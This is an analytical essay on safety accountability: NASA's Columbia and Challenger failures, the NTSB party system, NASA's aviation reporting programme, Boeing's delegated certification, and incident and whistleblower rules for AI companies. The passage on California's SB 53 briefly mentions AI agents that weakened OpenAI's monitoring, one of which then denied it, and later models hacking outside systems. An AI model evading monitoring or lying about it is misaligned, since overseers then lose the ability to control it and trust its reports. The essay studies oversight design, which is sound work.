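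The closest thing to a test of blameless reviews is a meta-analysis of a broader group of reviews. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) pooled 46 samples of teams and individuals who held debriefs, which they defined as discussions meant for learning and not for punishment. Debriefs improved performance by roughly 25% on average. This is good evidence for holding reviews, but the studies mostly compared debriefs with no debriefs, so they don't show how much removing blame contributes.

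In hospitals, reviews often end in weak remedies. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) examined 302 investigations at an American medical centre and found that the most common proposal was more training, and that the same kinds of accident kept happening.

The main objection is that blameless reviews excuse people who deserve blame. Wachter and Pronovost (2009) argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that "no blame" suits innocent slips but not a doctor who repeatedly refuses to clean her hands when the hospital has made it easy. They wanted penalties for breaking well-established safety rules. This seems right, and the distinction matters even more for managers. An engineer who misreads a log at 3 a.m. needs a better log, but an executive who lets a statement stand after learning that it is false has not made an innocent slip. A company can keep the review blameless and investigate deception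 separately, as long as it tells staff beforehand which conduct the promise of no blame covers.

Punishing individuals can also protect the organisation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) criticises investigations that identify the part that broke, find the person closest to it, and stop there. The organisation then replaces the part, retrains or replaces the person, and wrongly believes that it has solved the problem. But blaming "the culture" can be convenient too, because it doesn't require anyone to resign.

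### Studies designed by people who disagree

Opponents in a scientific dispute usually find flaws in each other's experiments after seeing the results. In an adversarial collaboration, they design a study together and agree beforehand roughly how strongly each possible result would support one side over the other.

Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) used this method to settle a dispute about money and happiness. Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. Working with Mellers as mediator, they found that happiness levels off only among the least happy fifth of people. Each man had been partly right, which may have made the result easier to accept.

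A similar exercise on AI achieved much less. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024), 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks discussing the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The participants understood each other's arguments better, but no experiment could settle most of what divided them.

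The method suits narrower questions. For example, Meta's scientists and their critics could have jointly repeated the Facebook deactivation study, agreeing in advance how to account for participants' expectations. But a company has to be willing to publish a result it dislikes, and whoever controls the data can call off the study.

### NASA after the loss of Columbia

NASA has tried several of these practices, and outsiders have reviewed it repeatedly for decades. On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to a case study NASA wrote for its own staff, the foam was roughly 21 to 27 inches long and moving at over 400 mph relative to the shuttle (NASA, 2013). Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

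While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked three times, through different routes, for pictures of the wing, which military telescopes or satellites might have supplied. The Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the foam strike, sent its request through the engineering department instead of the shuttle programme. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked whether anyone had a formal requirement for pictures. She couldn't find one, and the effort ended. The engineers could not show that the pictures were necessary without seeing the damage. Furniss reports testimony by Hal Gehman, chairman of the accident investigation board, that bureaucracy had also kept NASA from accepting a mapping agency's offer to take images. Gehman said nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome.

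NASA applied an unequal standard of proof to the foam strike on Columbia. It normally required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but this time they had to show that it was unsafe. Shuttles had been struck by foam before and had returned, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had relied on past success as a substitute for sound engineering. Officials told the board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board said that this "did not reflect reality". The officials may well have believed it, since an organisation that prides itself on caution can find it hard to notice when its practices no longer meet that standard.

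Reviewers warned NASA for years that its safety organisation lacked independence. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office independent of the programmes it oversaw. In 1990, government auditors found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres still got most of their money from activities they were supposed to check. A 1999 team again found too little independence, and a 2002 task force found that no truly independent safety function had the authority to halt a critical part of a mission.

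The board recommended a separate technical authority, a body of engineers with its own funding that would set technical requirements and decide on any exceptions. It would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Programme managers would no longer be able to decide that a known problem was acceptable when they needed to launch on time.

NASA set up a version of this, and an early test came in 2006. The agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for a flight of the shuttle Discovery, because foam might come off the tank again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery came home safely. Their objection had still reached the top of the agency, and Griffin had to take personal responsibility for the risk. When engineers wanted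 pictures of Columbia, their concern did not reach the top, and no one there had to take personal responsibility for the risk.

The arrangement worked less well in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster trouble while carrying two astronauts to the space station. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* (Clark, 2025) reports that NASA did not declare a mishap, which left it unclear who owned the risk and who could decide what to do. A member of NASA's safety panel said the confusion lasted all summer while engineers and managers pursued multiple tests. NASA eventually brought the capsule back empty. In February 2026, it placed the flight in its most serious class of mishap, recognising that a significant mishap could have occurred (NASA, 2026). The administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed decision-making and leadership as well as the hardware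 (NASASpaceflight, 2026). NASA could have applied its mishap criteria in the first week if they had clearly covered near misses.

That same month, NASA published the panel's annual report, which named technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* lists the panel's principles for technical authority, beginning with independence from cost and schedule pressure. The Challenger commission had asked for much the same 40 years earlier. NASA's experience suggests that a separate authority can make objections harder to ignore, but that it gradually loses its independence unless someone keeps defending it.

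### Professional identity as a remedy

Loyalty to a profession can distort judgment, but it might improve judgment if the profession prizes accuracy. The judges who set their politics aside on legal questions are an encouraging example. But most technologists have several identities at work. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, Robert Lund, head of engineering at the company that made its boosters, advised against launching in the cold. His superior told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and Lund changed his recommendation. The shuttle exploded the next day, killing seven people.

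Experiments on bankers tested whether reminding people of their occupation changes their behaviour. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) had 128 employees of a large bank toss coins in private and report the results, paying them for winning tosses. Those who had just answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2% of the time, while the others reported winning 51.6% of the time. A larger follow-up with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region found no such effect. Appealing to professional identity may therefore help or hurt, depending on what people in that workplace think a good professional does. Praise alone is unlikely to be enough, since the gamers who heard that gamers are clever complained less about the research but didn't think better of it.

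Showing people a code of ethics, which is meant to define a good professional, seems to do little to change their decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from software work. Some had first seen the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, but their decisions did not differ significantly from those of the others. The experiment could not test whether a code helps an engineer who wants something to cite in an argument with her manager.

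Licensing is stronger because an engineer who could lose her licence has a reason to refuse an order, and a manager can't easily override that reason. However, American states generally don't require engineers who design products for a manufacturer to be licensed, and hardly any programmers are. Evidence from other occupations is mixed. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) found that when American states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, maternal deaths fell by about 7%. But a 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing had improved quality in only 2 of 12 studies. None of this research measured whether licensed people judge evidence about their own mistakes more fairly.

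A licence can also give an engineer a reason to hide a mistake. In 1978, the structural engineer William LeMessurier discovered that the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper he had helped design, might fall in a strong storm. He feared for his career and considered keeping quiet, but then told the owners, and welders reinforced the joints at night. He later lectured to engineering students about it, and many engineers came to see him as a model of their profession. The people who lived and worked around the tower did not learn of the danger until 1995.

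## Outside investigation, protected reporting and audits

LeMessurier chose to tell the skyscraper's owners about his mistake when nobody outside his circle knew enough to make him. American aviation depends less on individual courage. The NTSB investigates crashes but has no regulatory power, and pilots can report their own errors to NASA, which can't punish them. Governments have copied parts of this system for driverless cars and AI, but have mostly let companies control the evidence.

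### How the NTSB investigates a crash

The agency has about 400 employees, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. Each year it investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents and about 60 accidents in other kinds of transport, according to its report *The Investigative Process*. It can't employ specialists in every aircraft, so it borrows them from the organisations involved in each accident.

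These organisations, called parties, often include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. The FAA takes part by law. The NTSB chooses the others and accepts only people with useful technical knowledge. Most representatives must sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which excludes lawyers and anyone acting for insurers or claimants. Parties may not withhold relevant information or discuss the investigation with journalists, and they need permission to share what they learn with colleagues outside the investigation.

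An investigation then goes roughly like this:

1. Small groups, each led by an NTSB investigator, examine one subject, such as the engines. Every member signs the group's notes, and anyone who still disagrees writes the objection into them.
2. The group's leader writes a factual report, and the parties check it for errors.
3. NTSB staff analyse the facts without the parties. Each party may submit its own explanation, which goes into a public file.
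4. The agency's board members (five when there are no vacancies) decide the probable cause of a major accident and vote on safety recommendations in public. The parties can't address them at that meeting.

The NTSB tries to finish within 12 to 24 months.

In National Transportation Safety Board investigations, manufacturers supply facts because they know the machine best, but they take no part in the analysis because its conclusion may damage their reputation. In the 1990s, some parties to the investigations proposed contributing to the analysis and approving it. Hall, in *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, answered that the board's investigations are credible because it is independent.

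The crash of USAir flight 427 near Pittsburgh in 1994, which killed all 132 people on board, supports Hall's view. The rudder of the Boeing 737 had swung hard to one side. Boeing argued that a pilot might well have held down the wrong pedal, while the pilots' union argued that the rudder had malfunctioned. Both sides may have been sincere, but neither was a suitable judge because each placed the fault outside its own group. After more than four years, the NTSB concluded that a valve had most likely jammed and moved the rudder the opposite way to the pilot's command.

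The NTSB isn't a regulator, because a regulator's decisions may be part of the cause of an accident. Airways Magazine's *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* explains that Congress separated the agency from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could examine the department's oversight. An agency that had approved an aircraft would have to judge its own decision after a crash, as the FAA did with the MAX. The disadvantage is that the NTSB can't order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to do anything.

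It also doesn't decide who is liable. Its rules describe an investigation as having "no adverse parties", and federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. This gives companies less reason to treat the investigators as opponents. The protection is incomplete because lawyers can use the factual reports in court. Rosa's *Federal Accident Investigations* describes continuing friction between investigation and litigation.

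### How well the party system works

The NTSB has enforced its ban on early public explanations. After the 2018 Mountain View crash, Tesla published statements blaming the driver during the investigation, and the NTSB removed it as a party, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. In 2024, Boeing gave reporters unreleased details about the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX that January, and the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation. A company can still put its explanation on the record, but only after its engineers have seen the same facts as everyone else.

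The system is weaker when a party fails to disclose information that nobody else knows exists. TWA flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing 230 people, and investigators suspected that heat had made the vapour in a fuel tank explosive. Boeing had a 1980 study of overheated fuel tanks on a military version of the same aircraft, but did not give it to the NTSB until 1999. The NTSB could not request the study earlier because it did not know the study existed. Boeing blamed poor communication between its military and commercial divisions, which may be true.

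Defenders of the party system said that everyone's conflicts of interest balanced out, while critics said the NTSB was too weak to make companies reveal damaging information (Salon, 1999). *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a study the NTSB commissioned from the research institute RAND, mostly supported the defenders. It found that the system works well under most circumstances, despite inherent conflicts of interest, but that inadequate training and facilities threatened the agency's ability to lead investigations. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported a proposal that the NTSB rely more on government laboratories and universities for expertise.

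The defenders' argument depends on the parties having opposing interests. Pilots' unions have the knowledge and motive to challenge a manufacturer. Chatbot users have no equivalent, so a party system for AI would have to find someone else to challenge the developer.

The number of lives the NTSB saves is hard to measure. No American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, but better engines, training and warning systems may also have contributed. Recipients adopt most of the agency's recommendations, though some refuse. Bureaucracy Times' *FAA Faces New Audit After Years of Rejected Helicopter Tour Safety Warnings* (2026) reports that the NTSB closed three recommendations on helicopter tours after judging the FAA's response unacceptable. The Department of Transportation's inspector general has opened an audit of how the FAA oversees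 those tours.

The NTSB's independence from the president has also weakened. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). A judge upheld the dismissal of Alvin Brown, an NTSB board member (Moore, 2026, *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim*). There is no sign that either ruling has changed a finding. But the government runs air traffic control, so board members will sometimes have to criticise an administration that can fire them.

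### Reporting a mistake to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects warnings before something goes wrong, whereas the NTSB mostly investigates afterward. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. Their employer had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* traces the reporting system to a 1974 crash investigation that revealed how little information people in aviation shared.

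The FAA began the programme on 30 April 1975, according to the agency's *Advisory Circular 00-46F* (2021). But pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA's *AC 00-46D* explains that the agency had NASA receive and analyse the reports in order to protect people's anonymity and increase the flow of information.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and others can report a hazard or a mistake to NASA. They write their name and contact details on a strip attached to the form. NASA's analysts may call with questions before they detach the strip and return it, according to Ready for Takeoff's *Get Out of Jail Free*. NASA (2021) says they also remove company names and any other details that could identify someone. NASA then numbers the report and can add it to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, NASA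 alerts the people who can fix it.

The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, the returned strip can save the reporter from a fine or suspension, though the violation may still go on record. To avoid the penalty, the reporter must have filed within ten days and have no FAA violation in the past five years. The mistake must also have been unintentional and not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

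Only the person named on the strip gets this protection (Gilbert, 2007, *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system*). A captain can't file for her first officer, so NASA often gets two accounts of the same event.

Suppose a pilot strays from her assigned altitude and thinks there is a 5% chance that the FAA will notice and suspend her licence for 60 days. If she says nothing, she loses three days of flying on average. Reporting it takes half an hour and almost eliminates the risk of suspension. She may want to keep quiet out of professional pride, but reporting is better for her career. Most of the Boeing and Cruise employees who had bad news, by contrast, had a career incentive to keep quiet.

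This incentive also skews the reports. AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the waiver, so NASA probably receives more reports of mistakes that someone might notice than of equally dangerous ones that nobody would. NASA also can't verify most of what they report. The database is therefore good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

NASA has received more than two million reports, which suggests that people in aviation trust it. There is less evidence that the reports prevent accidents. Some comes from American railways, which adopted a similar system that NASA also runs. A government evaluation found that the railway at an early site moved 31% more cars between incidents than before. But the evaluation covered only that site, and other things may have changed there too.

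A warning also does nothing unless someone acts on it. A reporting system can inform a regulator of a danger, but someone else has to make the regulator respond. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when planes and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

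### How Boeing came to check its own work

Under delegated certification, a manufacturer's own employees approve designs on the regulator's behalf. The company's staff therefore judge the evidence as well as supply it, whereas in an NTSB investigation they only supply it.

The FAA has delegated certification work for decades because manufacturers know their aircraft and the agency has too few engineers. In 2019, its acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. By the time of the 737 MAX, some 1,500 people at Boeing worked on the FAA's behalf, overseen by about 45 FAA employees. By November 2016, the FAA had let Boeing handle 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans.

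These employees had a duty to the FAA, but Boeing set their pay. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee obtained the results after the crashes. A Boeing engineer could therefore believe a design was unsafe, have the authority to say so, and still expect to suffer for it.

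In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA the power to approve the people Boeing chooses for this work and assigned FAA advisers to them. The law also banned managers from interfering with them, protected manufacturers' employees against retaliation, and required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture.

The panel reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. To make interference harder, Boeing had reorganised the unit that works on the FAA's behalf, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and decisions about whom to lay off first.

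The FAA found a case of this kind of pressure in its next investigation. Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) reports that a Boeing employee pressed a co-worker acting for the FAA to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule. The co-worker had already decided that the plane did not meet the rules. The FAA said the violations it fined Boeing for took place between September 2023 and February 2024, about three years after Congress banned such interference. The co-worker had at least recognised and recorded the fault, so the new protections may have done some good.

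The FAA sought the $3.1 million fine in September 2025 and Boeing paid it in January 2026, but the payment became public only in September 2026. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had investigated Boeing, called such fines a cost of doing business. He has a point, since Boeing took in that much revenue about every 25 minutes in 2024. The FAA's limit on MAX production after the Alaska Airlines blowout cost the company far more and was probably a better deterrent.

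In July 2026, the FAA restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the decision followed an eight-month safety review. Certifying that a particular aircraft is fit to fly is a narrower judgment than approving a system such as MCAS, but it is the same judgment the employee under pressure had been making.

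In November, the transportation department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers. A German trade report, *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, says the auditors will also examine the FAA's recently revised method of assessing risk. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) notes that the audit began while the FAA was returning authority to Boeing. The audit would have been more useful before the transfer.

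That month, Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, said that employees keep reporting problems if they feel heard, respected "and also protected", according to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026). A day earlier, the company's airliner division had announced it would cut 5% of its workforce. The expert panel had identified layoffs as a way to retaliate, so this would be a good time for the FAA to check who loses their job, although nobody has shown that Boeing uses layoffs to punish critics.

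### Crash reports from driverless cars

Driverless car companies have had to report crashes to NHTSA since 2021. The rule covers crashes in which an automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, including some involving driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot. In June 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five and stopped requiring reports of some minor ones.

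When a company reports its own incident, it writes the first official explanation. Cruise's written report in 2023 left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The company agreed in 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and later accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. NHTSA also had the full video to compare with the report. If Cruise had sent only the report, the omission would have been much harder to find.

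NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold details as business secrets. Tesla has routinely had its descriptions of crashes blacked out. In 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted many reports months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection. The rules don't require companies to report how far their cars drive, so calculating crash rates from the counts requires other data.

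The NTSB can investigate these crashes too, as it did in Mountain View. Driverless cars have both mandatory reporting and an outside investigator that doesn't have to accept the company's account. Other AI systems generally have no such investigator.

### Incident rules for AI companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

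The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal injured nobody, so it would probably not qualify. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring, one of which then denied it, are a closer case. If the company preferred to explain their behavior as "benign" over-persistence, it could conclude that it had nothing to report, and the state might never hear about the incident.

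The public learns even less, because SB 53 exempts the incident reports from the state's open-records law and the emergency services office is due to publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. The White House has proposed that federal law override state AI laws. A July copy of AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed the proposal as not enacted.

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm than California's SB 53, including damage to property, critical infrastructure and fundamental rights. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine them from August 2026. It can also demand documents and access to a model, which California's emergency services office can't do under SB 53.

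Separate rules apply to AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. Companies generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The deadline depends on the company finding a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so an engineer who sincerely discounts that link could delay the report. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for such systems, in many cases until December 2027.

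### What happens to AI staff who speak up

An employee who thinks her company has explained away an incident may want to tell someone outside. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after it became public in 2024.

SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates on their response. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices a danger while doing other work has to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, even though many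 dangerous things an AI laboratory might do are legal.

The EU extended its whistleblower law to breaches of the AI Act in August 2026. US senators introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI workers who report problems, including dangers that break no law.

Even a good law of this kind offers less protection than NASA's system. An AI employee who loses her job may have to spend years proving why, while a pilot has the returned strip before the FAA takes any action. A neutral body could receive AI workers' reports and remove their names, but anonymity would be harder to protect because only five people may have seen a particular test result, whereas thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake.

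Protected reporting would not help if the only people who hear a warning have already rejected it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings reached people with the power to act, but the staff also needed someone outside management who was required to hear them.

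### The White House accord and its auditors

The same day as that report, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The committee is the accord's most promising feature because it lets the auditor report problems without going through the executives.

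The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

On 3 December, the companies and the administration agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They have until 31 December to form their internal teams and hire auditors. Minimum standards for their controls are due by 31 January 2027, and they will aim for a board committee to review compliance by then. The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract.

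The companies will choose and pay their auditors, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this can make audits less accurate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. When plants chose and paid their auditors as usual, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent checks found that 59% did.

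Suppose there were 100 such plants and the auditors' seven reports of excess pollution were all correct. They would have passed the other 93 plants, of which 41 were clean and 52 were not. A pass therefore raised the chance that a plant was clean only from 41% to 44%. Clean plants were only about 1.1 times as likely to pass as the others (the likelihood ratio).

For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. They later added bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the plants polluted less. If the same reduction applied to the 100 plants, only about 10 dirty ones would pass, and a plant that passed would have an 80% chance of being clean.

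The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from how the auditors were paid. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. But the American government could copy the arrangement cheaply by having the six companies pay into a fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

### How the designs compare

The table covers the accord as the companies and the White House have described it so far.

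| Arrangement | Who pays the examiner | Who sees the raw evidence | Who may publish | The person who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB investigation | Taxpayers | NTSB and the parties' technical staff | NTSB | Aviation law bans retaliation, but the FAA can still act against mistakes |
| NASA reporting system | Taxpayers | NASA's analysts | NASA, without names | Anonymity, and usually no fine or suspension |
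| Delegated certification | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, and the FAA when it asks | The FAA, except for trade secrets | The law bans retaliation, but the expert panel found ways around it |
| Driverless car crash reports | The company writes the report, and taxpayers fund NHTSA | The company, and NHTSA when it asks | NHTSA, often with redactions | Federal law bans retaliation and offers rewards in some cases |
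| SB 53 | The company writes the report | The company | California, in anonymised summaries | The law protects certain safety staff |
| EU AI Act | The company writes the report | The company, and the AI Office when it asks | Authorities, except for trade secrets | EU law bans retaliation |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | Not specified | No protection specified |

The aviation systems give the raw evidence to someone the company doesn't pay. Most of the AI rules start with the company's own account, and an outsider has to suspect a problem before asking for more. Identity-protective reasoning can do the most damage when the company prepares that account, because the people who decide whether something was an incident may be the ones it would embarrass.

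### Cost, secrecy and the investigators' own loyalties

The NTSB conducts independent investigations on a budget of only about $140 million a year, partly because it borrows experts from the parties to each investigation. An AI safety board could do the same, and would need to, because the people who best understand a laboratory's systems work there. Checking every model before release would cost much more, just as it would cost the FAA much more to certify every aircraft without Boeing's help.

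A stronger objection is that publishing everything could help hackers and reveal trade secrets. The NTSB lets companies mark trade secrets but can disclose them when safety requires it. When METR assessed Anthropic, Anthropic decided what to redact. An official investigator could see everything and publish a shorter version, so at least the company would not choose what the public learned.

Governments can be secretive too. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects that the administration has kept its separate framework for reviewing frontier AI confidential. Outsiders can't tell a careful review from a lenient one if reviewers work in secret.

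Regulators and investigators can also come to favour the industry they examine, a problem political scientists call capture. The FAA's reliance on Boeing is one example. The Congressional Research Service described concerns that companies lobbied NTSB officials over the wording of findings. Investigators often come from the industry because that is where people learn how aircraft work, and some may hope to return. Banning such people would make an agency independent but less able to spot a bad explanation.

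Outside investigators also have identities to protect, including national ones. EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, killing 217 people, and Egypt asked the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to lead the investigation. The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer had put the plane into its dive, while Egypt's investigators blamed a mechanical fault. The airline belonged to the Egyptian state and an American company had built the aircraft, so each country's investigators had reached the conclusion that favored their own side. The evidence supported the NTSB's conclusion better, because the flight recorder showed that someone had shut off fuel to the engines during the dive, and tests found no mechanical fault that fitted the data. The NTSB had published the facts separately from its conclusion, so engineers with no stake in either country could check this.
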